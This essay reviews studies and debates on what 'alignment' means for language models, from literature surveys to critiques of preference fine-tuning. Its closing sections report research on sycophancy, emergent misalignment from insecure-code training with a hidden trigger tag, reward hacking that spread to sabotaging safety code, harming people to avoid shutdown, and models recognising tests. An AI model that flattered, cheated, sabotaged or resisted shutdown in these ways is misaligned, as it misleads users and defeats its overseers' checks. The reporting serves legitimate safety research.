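In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) studied how language researchers decide which AI behaviour is socially desirable. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for work published between 2022 and 5 August 2025. Of the 37,260 entries from that period, 34,135 had an English abstract.

Dönmez and Falenska kept a paper if its title or abstract contained at least two of seven keywords: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". The shortened forms also match longer words such as "reinforcement" and "preferences". This left 1,089 papers. A program sorted them by topic, and they removed ten topics that were mainly about something else, such as medicine, computer code and machine translation. Another was summarization, so this step might have removed a paper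 like Stiennon and colleagues' from 2020.

Three master's students in computational linguistics then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers. They judged that 497 were about alignment and that 291 of these also dealt with its social side. Dönmez and Falenska dropped ten that involved images or other media, which left 281.

To check their consistency, the students first labelled the same 100 papers in two rounds and discussed their disagreements. In the second round, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.80 on whether a paper was about alignment and 0.73 on whether it had a social side, which are good scores for such judgements. The students then named what each paper aligned a model to. Dönmez and Falenska's main finding depends on this step, but they report no agreement score for it.

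The study excluded the other 206 alignment papers as purely "technical". Many were probably about preference fine-tuning. When the program sorted the 1,089 papers, the largest topic it could identify was preference optimization, RLHF, DPO and reward modelling, with 211 papers. Only 75 of the final 281 papers have a similar focus. Its share of the 497 would be 15% if none of the alignment papers that dropped out had this focus, and 59% if all of them did. The division between technical and social papers was also not sharp, since the 281 include the paper on ODPO, one of the many variants of DPO.

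### Targets and topics

Dönmez and Falenska distinguish an alignment target from a normative concept. The target is the behaviour a system should show, such as being safe or fair. The normative concept is the standard that makes this behaviour desirable, such as people's values, moral judgements or social norms. The phrase "alignment with human values" in an abstract refers to a normative concept but not a target, so readers still don't know what the model will do differently.

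The students labelled targets in their own words and could give a paper more than one label. They used "underspecified" when an abstract did not clearly state a target. Dönmez and Falenska merged the 25 resulting labels into broader ones. Separately, a program sorted each of the 281 papers into one of ten groups by the vocabulary of its abstract. The table shows the larger categories from both methods and combines two of the program's groups under preference optimization.

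| Category | Papers with this target (students) | Papers in this group (program) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 69 | – |
| Preference optimization | – | 75 |
| Safety | 62 | 32 |
| Culture | 33 | 16 |
| Social and sociodemographic factors | 32 | – |
| Personalization | 31 | 25 |
| Morals and ethics | 26 | 22 |
| Factuality | 22 | 17 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 45 |
| Values | 15 | 28 |
| Languages | 10 | 21 |

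The two columns differ because the students recorded each paper's aim, while the program sorted papers by vocabulary, which often reflects the method. A paper that used DPO to teach a model to refuse harmful requests could count under safety in the first column and preference optimization in the second. The 75 papers are therefore those whose vocabulary is mostly about preference data and reward models, and some of them have a clear target.

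The most frequent label, "underspecified", covers about a quarter of the papers. None of the 25 labels is "human preferences" or "helpfulness", so an abstract that promised only to align a model with human preferences had no obvious label except "underspecified". If the students gave such abstracts that label, some of the 69 papers use "alignment" in the narrow sense, and the students recorded them as lacking a target.

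Dönmez and Falenska treat human preferences as evidence of what people find desirable, which leaves open which behaviour is wanted, by whom and why. Preferences could still be defended as a measurable target in their own right. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who define their standard only by general preferences avoid the stronger phrase "human values" or justify using it. This is reasonable, and it would rule out many of the standard opening sentences in preference-training papers.

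Even papers that say they align models to "values" may mean very different things by the word. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all 66 papers in the groups on values, morals and culture, and a selection of the others. Some of these papers rest on established work in social science, such as Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes tensions like the one between openness to change and conservatism. Others use "values" for whatever their method can extract, including signals in human feedback and directions in a model's internal activity.

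### An earlier baseline

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) provides a comparison from just before the boom in preference training. Kirk, Bean and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology and the language section of arXiv for titles with at least two keywords from a list that included "align", "human", "feedback", "prefer", "honest" and "helpful". Their search ended on 17 February 2023, three months before DPO appeared.

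The search found 175 different articles. Two of the researchers read the abstracts and introductions and kept 57 that tried to fit language systems to human preferences or values and that contained experiments, data or models. They added 38 articles from the references of those 57. Of the resulting 95, 72 were about training models, and the review concentrates on them. The researchers filled in a form for each article, recording, among other things, whether it used the term "preferences" or "values", how it defined them, and who supplied the feedback.

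Twenty-two of the 72 articles came out between 2014 and 2019 and used older kinds of language model. They tried to satisfy preferences, for example by preserving an author's personality in translation or adjusting how formal a text was, and none sought alignment with human values. Kirk and colleagues found two main motives among the other 50, which used large language models. Some researchers wanted socially desirable text, which they described in vague terms such as "pro-social" or having a "positive impact on society". Others wanted more practical improvements, such as better summaries or more engaging conversation, and seldom discussed whether people agree on what is better. Some, including those who followed Anthropic's criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, had both motives.

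The stated aims in this literature became more ambitious over time. Language researchers had been learning from people's preferences for years without claiming to align anything with human values, and some began to make that claim after 2019. Critics who complain that the word's meaning has narrowed can also be right, because they compare today's usage with that of Russell, MIRI and Christiano, whose work appeared mostly outside language-processing journals and conferences.

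The meanings of these terms varied a good deal between articles. A preference could be something useful, a matter of stylistic taste or a principle of behaviour, and "values" could mean acceptable social conduct or decisions unlikely to cause harm. Articles were also vague about whose preferences they used. Only 9 of the 50 documented their raters well. In most of them fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and in one of Anthropic's studies 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback.

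Sorting articles by motive involves judgement. The two readers both assessed 70 articles for inclusion and agreed on 82% of them. They initially disagreed about two papers that used similar methods for machine translation, because it was unclear whether a good translation is a matter of fact or of taste. They also placed Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper in the group with practical motives, which fits its arguments about capability but leaves out its concern with AI safety.

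### The literature on value alignment

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review work closer to the older tradition. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers up to November 2023. Their search terms included "value align", "alignment problem" and "human preference", and they ran further searches on virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems.

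The searches returned 734 results. The team screened these and added papers from their bibliographies, ending up with 172. One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then the full text of 85. The coder started without a fixed list of categories, labeled passages, and gradually grouped the labels into six themes, including how to represent values, how people and machines work together, and how to design aligned systems.

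McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers broadly agree on what value alignment is about, but that their definitions are "diverse and often shallow". Some follow the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and define alignment as coordinating the objectives of a person and a machine. Others state a general goal without saying how to reach it, and one group defines alignment as a choice between social norms. Researchers often use values, goals and preferences interchangeably to describe what a system should align with. The review distinguishes between them, describing values as general and abstract, goals as values applied to a situation, and preferences as rankings of the options. Someone might value health, set a goal of exercising more and prefer swimming to running, and a system that learned only the preference would have little information about the value.

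Worry about very capable machines still appears in these 172 papers, about a quarter of which cite Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. The experiments are usually much smaller in scope. In one, an agent has to learn to throw a bag of rubbish into a bin instead of into another agent's path. McKinlay and colleagues point out that almost nobody would call throwing it into the other agent's path aligned, so success shows that the agent learned the intended behaviour, but not that it can handle people whose values differ.

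The review also groups different methods under one name. It says that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning "evolved" into RLHF, but the language model in ordinary RLHF maximizes a score it is given, while the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is still learning what the human wants.

The team included only papers that defined value alignment at least indirectly, for example by proposing a method for it, so the review cannot show how often researchers give no definition. The team also left papers about a single value, such as fairness, out of the full coding. Those papers probably have the clearest targets, so excluding them would make the field look vaguer.

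A larger review, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), similarly describes the lack of clear definitions as a significant obstacle to collaboration between fields. It covers more than 400 papers on human-computer interaction, language and machine learning, dating from 2019 to January 2024.

### What developers disclose

University researchers can leave a target vague without much consequence, but a company that trains a model has to give its labelers instructions. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis examined the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, Chalkidis asked ten questions, including which objectives the developers chose, who chose them and how labelers should handle conflicts, and graded the available information on a scale from 0 to 4.

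All six families had the same three broad objectives, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, which closely follow the criteria of Askell and colleagues. On this evidence, the developers were much more consistent than the academic papers. But developers prioritized these objectives differently. Meta told people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response, whereas OpenAI had put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training data. Two models could therefore both count as aligned with the same objectives and still treat the same request differently.

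For half of the model families, the documents did not state who had chosen the objectives. Only Anthropic and Alibaba claimed that their objectives represented "human values". Anthropic based its claim partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it had used in writing Claude's principles. Alibaba wrote that post-training brings Qwen into harmony with human values. Chalkidis calls "value" a "weasel word" that makes the narrow aims of a commercial service sound universal, but then uses "value" and "objective" interchangeably, a habit that McKinlay and colleagues criticize.

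The documents became less informative over time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early work in detail, but later reports mostly covered test results and new abilities. The study's most recent models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, date from 2025, and their documentation does not explain how the companies used human preference data, if they used any. A company may have precise instructions that it keeps private, so a missing answer in this study does not show that its developers had no target.

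Chalkidis also described alignment fairly narrowly, as "primarily in the form of" RLHF, and excluded the reports on the first Llama and Qwen models because they did not involve alignment from human feedback. It is unsurprising, then, that the remaining developers all collected comparisons between answers. The study cannot show whether companies also use "alignment" for other work, because it looked for alignment mainly in preference training.

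### How the search terms shape the answers

The table compares the four studies that recorded targets or definitions in most detail.

| Study | Material | What the coders read | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 2023 | 95 papers, of which 72 are about training | Abstracts and introductions to select papers, then a detailed form for each | Vague social aims and practical aims, with inconsistent definitions |
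| Chalkidis, 2025 | Documentation for six model families | Technical reports and model cards | The same three objectives, often with no word on who chose them |
| McKinlay and colleagues, 2025 | 172 papers | Abstracts, introductions and conclusions, and the full text of 85 | Diverse and often shallow definitions |
| Dönmez and Falenska, 2026 | 281 papers | Titles and abstracts, with close reading of some papers | Targets most often unclear, with safety next |

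Three of the seven keywords in the 2026 study, "feedback", "reinforc" and "prefer", belong to the vocabulary of RLHF. An abstract about aligning a model with human preferences matches both "align" and "prefer", which is enough to enter the sample. An abstract about whether an aligned model might hide its goals from its supervisors could match only "align" and be left out. "Align" occurred in 3,344 abstracts, and at least two thirds of these matched no other keyword. Many were no doubt about aligning words or images, but some may have been about alignment in the broad sense.

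The same study's search was good at finding papers on preference training, but its final selection removed purely technical papers and so tended to exclude that work, which pushes the result the other way. The study also left out the keyword "norm" because it matched too many irrelevant words, although social norms are one of the three standards in its framework. The figures of 69 and 75 therefore describe socially minded language research and should not be read as shares of all alignment papers.

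McKinlay and colleagues' sample had a different bias, because they searched for "value align" and required a definition. This favoured papers that discuss alignment as a problem over papers that use the word in passing for a stage of training. Scopus also leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences, where much of the work on preference training appears. The six themes kept roughly the same share of papers from year to year, which suggests that this part of the literature did not narrow before 2024, but this is weak evidence about the people who were adopting RLHF at the time.

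All four studies also record aims better than they test whether "alignment" has become the name of a method. Suppose every paper in a sample used DPO, some to make models safer, some to make them more factual and some to suit different cultures. Coding the papers only by target would find several meanings of "alignment" and miss that they all used the word for the same method. Testing for that would require coding both targets and methods in the same papers, including the technical ones, with the same rules for earlier and later years.

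Relying on abstracts is also a problem because they leave little room to explain whose preferences are meant. A student following the 2026 rules might well have marked the InstructGPT abstract "underspecified", although the body of the paper explains whose preferences shaped the model. An abstract can also claim alignment with human values when the experiments measure only how often GPT-4 prefers one answer to another. Coders who read only that abstract would record a clear, ambitious target without knowing that the paper never tested it.

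## Is "alignment" now a synonym for preference fine-tuning?

"Alignment" is not literally a synonym for preference fine-tuning. Jan Leike, whose 2018 paper gave the InstructGPT team its first definition of "aligned", now works at Anthropic. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes the company's models as much more aligned in November 2025 than in May. The main evidence came from automated tests for behaviour such as deception and blackmail, not from scores for how much people like the models' answers.

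Most critics of the word "alignment" do not claim that it is literally a synonym for preference fine-tuning. Some argue that the word has no content, or that it lumps together problems with different solutions. Others argue that it makes chatbots sound safer than they are, or that human preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. These complaints need separate answers because a word can have a clear meaning and still name a bad goal.

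### A word that anyone can fill

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier. Such a term unites people because it stands for something nobody opposes and each group can give it its own meaning. For example, a party can campaign for "change" and win votes from people who want opposite changes. A footnote lists what other researchers wanted to align AI with: people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations, goals and several kinds of preference.

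For Laclau, an empty signifier also hides who holds power. Particular people choose the values and write the labelers' instructions, but the phrase "aligned with human values" sounds as if it concerns everyone. The instructions can't be as vague as the phrase, because a developer must tell labelers what to look for.

Kirk and colleagues divide this step into two decisions. Developers first decide whether to ask about something broad, such as which answer is better, or about specific traits, such as honesty. Then they either define the terms in detail (the prescriptive approach) or let labelers interpret them (the descriptive approach). The table gives an example of each combination.

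| | Broad question | Specific traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Google's dialogue data for LaMDA, with a definition of safety from the company's own principles |
| **Descriptive** | Votes on Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (Bai and colleagues) |

Anthropic's dialogues, for example, count as specific because Bai and colleagues named the traits they wanted, and as descriptive because they deliberately let the crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Two workers could therefore choose different answers as more harmless while both following their instructions.

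OpenAI's labelers, by contrast, had a detailed description of a good summary. They disagreed with the researchers 23% of the time, and the researchers could reasonably treat much of this disagreement as error. The same rate of disagreement in the Anthropic data might show that people have different ideas of harm. Both datasets train a reward model in the same way, with a loss function that doesn't distinguish error from a difference of opinion.

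The categories are sometimes hard to apply. Stanford's collection of Reddit votes comes with a note that upvotes represent helpfulness, but Kirk and colleagues classify it as broad because Reddit's readers never received that definition. They also found Ziegler's team taking both positions on a single page of the 2019 paper, calling the evaluation of summaries subjective but also discussing averaging away the "noise" in people's labels.

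In the vaguest case found, researchers asked labelers how far an edit improved a response's "alignment with human values" but left them to decide what the phrase meant.

The best reply to the charge comes from the same framework. Once someone has collected data, "aligned" has a meaning that others can look up, even if it is only "what visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for". The word is ambiguous because its meaning varies between datasets, but it is not empty. Kirk and colleagues also expect labelers to agree about extreme cases even without instructions, since most people assume that a chatbot should not try to hurt anyone.

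The charge is more convincing against abstracts, where the word often appears without the instructions. Dönmez and Falenska's students could not identify a clear target in about a quarter of the abstracts they read. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of data they have, which would take a sentence or two. They do not ask researchers to abandon the word or to prefer one kind of data.

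### Several problems under one name

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the word has too much content. Grietzer wrote the essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, and drew on notes by a colleague, tushita jha. It lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents from taking over
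- making the way an AI processes information intelligible to people
- making AI good at solving the problems that users or designers specify
- protecting people's ability to act for themselves
- getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function
- making sure that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society

Anyone who calls one of these "the" alignment problem assumes that solving it would solve the others, or at least that it matters most. Grietzer's example is the dispute over work that makes models more reliable at their tasks. Many mainstream researchers call this alignment, while people who worry about an AI takeover dismiss it as capability research. Grietzer thinks both sides should explain how they expect progress on reliability to affect the risk of a takeover, a question they can avoid by arguing about what counts as alignment.

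The essay is even more critical of an older use of the word, which Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model. This view grew out of Russell's research group. It holds that an AI is safe and beneficial if it has learned what people value, and will try to seize power if it has not. Grietzer objects that we treat our friends well without knowing everything they care about, so an AI may not need a complete account of human values to behave well. Learning those values would not be enough either, because an AI could understand what people care about without caring about it. Returning to the word's 2014 meaning would therefore not satisfy Grietzer.

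A workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, which a commenter cited as proof that the wider field now uses "alignment" mostly for task reliability, is a poor example. Its name, ARLET, stands for "Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists", and it aimed to align those two groups of researchers. Anyone who searches for the word and reads quickly can make this mistake, and the counts of Google hits are another example of it.

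Another distinction is between getting a system to pursue a chosen goal and choosing a good goal. A dictator who used a perfectly obedient AI to harm people would have solved the first problem but not the second. In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong proposed calling the two problems "aimability" and "goalcraft", but neither name became common. The terms "intent alignment" and "value alignment" mark much the same distinction, which writers on advanced AI were arguing about well before RLHF became popular.

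In 2018, Christiano limited "alignment" to an AI's motives, leaving out its competence. The researcher Wei Dai objected that this excluded urgent problems, such as how to stop other AI systems from manipulating people's values. Christiano replied that definitions should not decide which research gets priority, and regretted having justified the narrower definition partly by calling the excluded problems less urgent. So people had accused Christiano of narrowing the word before anyone made the same charge against papers on preference training.

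The best defence of a broad label came from another commenter on Grietzer's essay, who compared "alignment" to "ethics". Someone who studies ethics might be working out who should receive donated organs or asking whether moral claims can be true. The label is still informative, and people add an adjective when they need more detail. Another commenter preferred adding more specific terms to persuading everyone to change their vocabulary.

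Researchers already qualify the word when they write "value alignment" or "safety alignment". This works as long as they keep the qualifier, and the 2025 paper on superficial knowledge shows how confusing "alignment" can be without one. A chatbot that politely does what you ask could easily seem aligned in every sense, whereas philosophers are unlikely to confuse a theory of organ donation with one about moral truth.

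### Does the word make chatbots sound safer?

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Scott Krueger, an AI professor and safety researcher, distinguishes between getting a language model to do what people want and getting it to want to do it. GPT-3 shows why the two can seem alike. If you gave it "Strawberry -> Fraise" and "Orange -> Orange", followed by "Apple ->", it would probably reply "Pomme". It could translate but did not reliably follow an instruction to do so. Further training made it act as if it wanted to help.

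After that training, people could see that the model did what they asked, but not why. Krueger calls the problem of finding out why "assurance". Krueger argues that when a company describes a model as aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's own researchers. Krueger also objects to calling a model simply "aligned", because every current model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is too much.

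Even Krueger finds the distinction hard to maintain. Later in the same essay, Krueger explains "intent alignment" as meaning that an AI "behaves as intended". That describes what the AI does, whereas Christiano's definition concerned what it is trying to do.

plex (2026), in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, makes a blunter version of the argument. The author, who writes under that name, accuses AI companies and much of the safety community of using "alignment" for getting products to do roughly what people ask. A system that met this standard might still help someone build a more capable system with no safeguards at all. plex thinks the easier problem gets more attention because it suits the companies' existing skills, gives quick results, makes money and is easier for funders to judge.

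According to plex, a system is not aligned in the original, harder sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks other models' safeguards. One reader objected that a safety researcher might need that code to study a defence, and a well-meaning AI could reasonably agree to write it. Another pointed out that society can control dangerous technology in other ways, as it does with nuclear weapons, so the model need not prevent every misuse.

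plex's "original sense" is also a selective account of the word's history. plex writes that someone, probably Russell, coined the term around 2014 for the problem of building minds that remain safe once they are far more capable than people. Krueger gives a similar account in the first part of the essay. But Russell's essay from that year already extended it to fairly unintelligent machines. Applying the word to present systems was therefore part of its meaning from the start, although Russell certainly had more in mind than helpful answers.

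Christiano has defended this wider application. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) came out two weeks after ChatGPT and uses nearly the same definition of alignment as the 2018 post. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe without alignment at 10–20%, but also called existing systems misaligned. ChatGPT, for example, often made up facts and defended them when users objected. Fixing such faults could give researchers practice for fixing more dangerous faults.

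Christiano's examples fit this definition imperfectly. A model may invent a fact because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and Christiano does not count ignorance as misalignment. A model that defends the invented fact is a better example of misalignment, if it has the knowledge to recognize the error. The assurance problem arises here too, because a user usually cannot tell whether ignorance or misalignment caused the behavior.

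Christiano worried that if companies presented very cautious, inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who found them annoying might turn against alignment research as a whole. One reader replied that this had already happened and that "alignment" now seemed to mean making AI express the correct politics. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper accepted the worry about a backlash but disputed that work on present systems is separate from work on extinction risk.

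People working on the broad alignment problem developed RLHF for language models. Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards more ambitious schemes such as debate, and thought that building the simple version would show where it failed. But this origin does not show that later research on RLHF helps solve the broad problem. Christiano does not think that improving RLHF is automatically alignment research, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses.

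Krueger and plex argue that people believe models are safer because developers call them aligned, but they offer no survey or experiment. The researchers who praise current models most also tend to warn about later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher at Anthropic adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

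The word "aligned" may mislead buyers more easily than researchers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because Anthropic said its training method made them value-aligned, and that nobody had independently evaluated the claim. Searching archives is a low-risk use, so it may matter little here whether the claim is true, but the case shows a buyer treating "aligned" as a recommendation.

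The shared word may also have done some good by leading some people who began by making chatbots more helpful to read about scalable oversight or deception. The growth in safety papers since 2023 is consistent with this, but it could also have happened because capable chatbots made the risks easier to believe in, and nobody has asked the newcomers what attracted them. Krueger remembers that, because of language models, the problems safety researchers had worked on for years went from ridicule to the centre of AI "almost overnight".

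### Are preferences the right target?

So far the critics have mostly accepted that aligning AI with what people want would be good if someone could do it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They use "preferentist" for the related views that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that an aligned AI should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

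The mathematics of reward models contains the first of these views. A common way to describe imperfect human choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person chooses option $c$, $U(c)$ is how much good the person expects from it, and the sum runs over all the options. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the RLHF penalty. With only two answers to choose from, the formula becomes

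$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(U(y_1) - U(y_2))\big)$$

If $\beta$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, with utility in place of the reward. When one answer is better by 1 unit of utility, a person with $\beta$ at 0 chooses at random, a person with $\beta$ at 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta$ at 3 picks it 95% of the time.

Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and every utility in the formula leaves the probabilities the same, because the two minus signs cancel. A person who picks an answer 73% of the time may therefore usually choose what is good for them, or may have exactly the opposite interests and usually choose what is bad for them. The comparisons alone cannot rule out the second possibility, implausible as it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations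 does not solve the problem either.

In practice, developers assume that people usually choose what is better for them. This assumption is sensible for most questions but fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If labelers reliably choose answers that mislead them, the reward model will learn to score misleading answers highly, and more comparisons will only reinforce the error.

Another difficulty is that some answers can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a patient asks about a risky operation and gets one frank answer and one gentle answer. The patient may be unable to call either better, because honesty and kindness both matter and there is no common scale for comparing them. Correcting a spelling mistake in the frank answer would improve it slightly without making the choice any easier. If the two answers had been equally good, the correction should have settled it.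 A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can only record a near tie, as it would for two answers that nobody could tell apart.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit a system's role. They argue that a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and that the people it affects should help negotiate what that means. A good assistant might decline to flatter someone who would enjoy it, much as a good accountant does not just report the profits a client hopes for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their arguments relatively brief and do not present them as decisive. They also leave open the hard practical problem of who takes part in these negotiations and what happens when the negotiations fail.

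A defender of preference training can accept much of this criticism, because labelers need not report what they personally enjoy. In the final evaluations for InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which is closer to a standard for an assistant than to personal taste. If developers asked labelers which answer a good assistant would give, RLHF and DPO could train on those judgments without any change to the loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference training, recognize the same possibility when they complain that developers confuse judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences.

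This critique is therefore about the choice of target, and it also applies to much of the older work. The cooperative game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also uses a reward function to describe what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call both that line of work and RLHF preferentist. The narrow sense of "alignment" inherited the assumption that a reward function can describe what a person wants from the broad sense.

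Smart and colleagues looked for the assumption in the literature. They started from four influential papers: the 2017 paper that introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, Askell's and Bai's papers from Anthropic, and the InstructGPT paper. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and mention value alignment, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. They read these 94 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

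Smart and colleagues at first assumed that papers on value alignment would define "value", and added a question about it only after an early round of reading. Most of the 94 papers gave no definition and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. So many papers used language models in place of human raters that Smart and colleagues also added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any people.

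The result is more informative about some parts of the field than others. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. A collection that started from Russell's essays or MIRI's agenda might have looked different. But these papers were frequently cited and treated values as a central subject, so one would most expect to find a definition in them.

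Other researchers are trying to add what preferences leave out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick" models of value for both AI systems and institutions. These models include the reasons and circumstances that make an action kind or cruel, while a preference records only which option someone picked.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", not about an AI that loves humanity. A compliant system follows its instructions sensibly even when someone tries to trick it. This standard is less demanding than sharing human values but more demanding than earning high preference scores, since a model can please most of its users and still break its rules under pressure.

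### When people prefer the wrong answer

The narrow and broad senses of alignment can differ in practice. Training a model to win comparisons does not always make it serve people better, because a flattering answer can win a comparison and still leave the person worse informed.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose training included human feedback in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers used "sycophancy" to mean telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In one test, they asked an assistant factual questions and, after each answer, said they didn't think it was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

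The researchers also examined whether preference data favours such behaviour. They wrote messages from users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions, and scored possible replies with Claude 2's reward model. A well-written reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the agreeing reply won much less often, but still 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human judges sometimes chose the agreeing reply too.

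A model that learns to flatter under these conditions is better aligned in the narrow sense, because its answers score higher on preference data, but it is misaligned by the older definition in the Codex paper. Claude 1.3 was capable of doing what the user needed, since it had just given the correct answer, and it abandoned that answer when challenged.

Some of the flattery was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the study does not show that preference training caused all of it. Training against the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and people usually preferred a correct answer with a good explanation. Better instructions and better-informed labelers could probably reduce the gap, at least on questions where someone knows the truth.

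### Misalignment from a narrow task

Other experimental papers use "misalignment" for behaviour that has little to do with losing a preference comparison. For the best known, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The training used no human preferences, and the examples contained nothing about how AI should treat people.

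The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave users dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

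A comparison model trained on the same insecure code behaved normally when the user in its examples asked for the flaws for a computer security class, so the misalignment apparently depended on whether the assistant was deceiving someone. Unlike a model trained to accept harmful requests, the misaligned model still often refused them, so a loss of safety alignment does not describe what had gone wrong.

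Any sensible labeler would reject an answer that endorsed enslaving humanity, so ordinary preference data could detect many of these failures. But in another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the tag was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. Labelers who never saw the tag would have thought the model was well aligned.

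*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for newer models. The researchers used language models to rate the answers, so the figures depend on how reliable those ratings are. The prompts were also unusual, and an answer that praises tyranny does not prove that a model has a lasting goal. The researchers nevertheless treated misalignment as a tendency that carries over from one task to very different ones, which a preference score for a single answer does not measure.

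*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, provides the clearest comparison with RLHF. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

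The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. In this experiment, preference fine-tuning produced alignment in the narrow sense but left the model misaligned in the broad sense. The researchers also found effective remedies, including more varied prompts in the RLHF training. The failure therefore arose partly because the training covered too few situations, and not simply because it used preferences.

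The audits behind Leike's optimism test for failures of this kind. One language model sets up a situation to elicit bad behaviour from the model being tested, and another model judges the result. The first model might pose as a customer of a dark-web shopping assistant, or tell the tested model that it will be shut down unless it harms someone. Leike calls this the best measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to do so.

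According to Leike, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards Anthropic nearly eliminated a group of failures in which models acting as agents harmed people to avoid a shutdown. The company used example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward models. Part of the remedy for misalignment in this wider sense was therefore more of the training that critics say has taken over the word "alignment". Leike expects such methods to become less reliable once models do work that people cannot follow, because researchers would then be improving scores on a test they could not read or fully trust.
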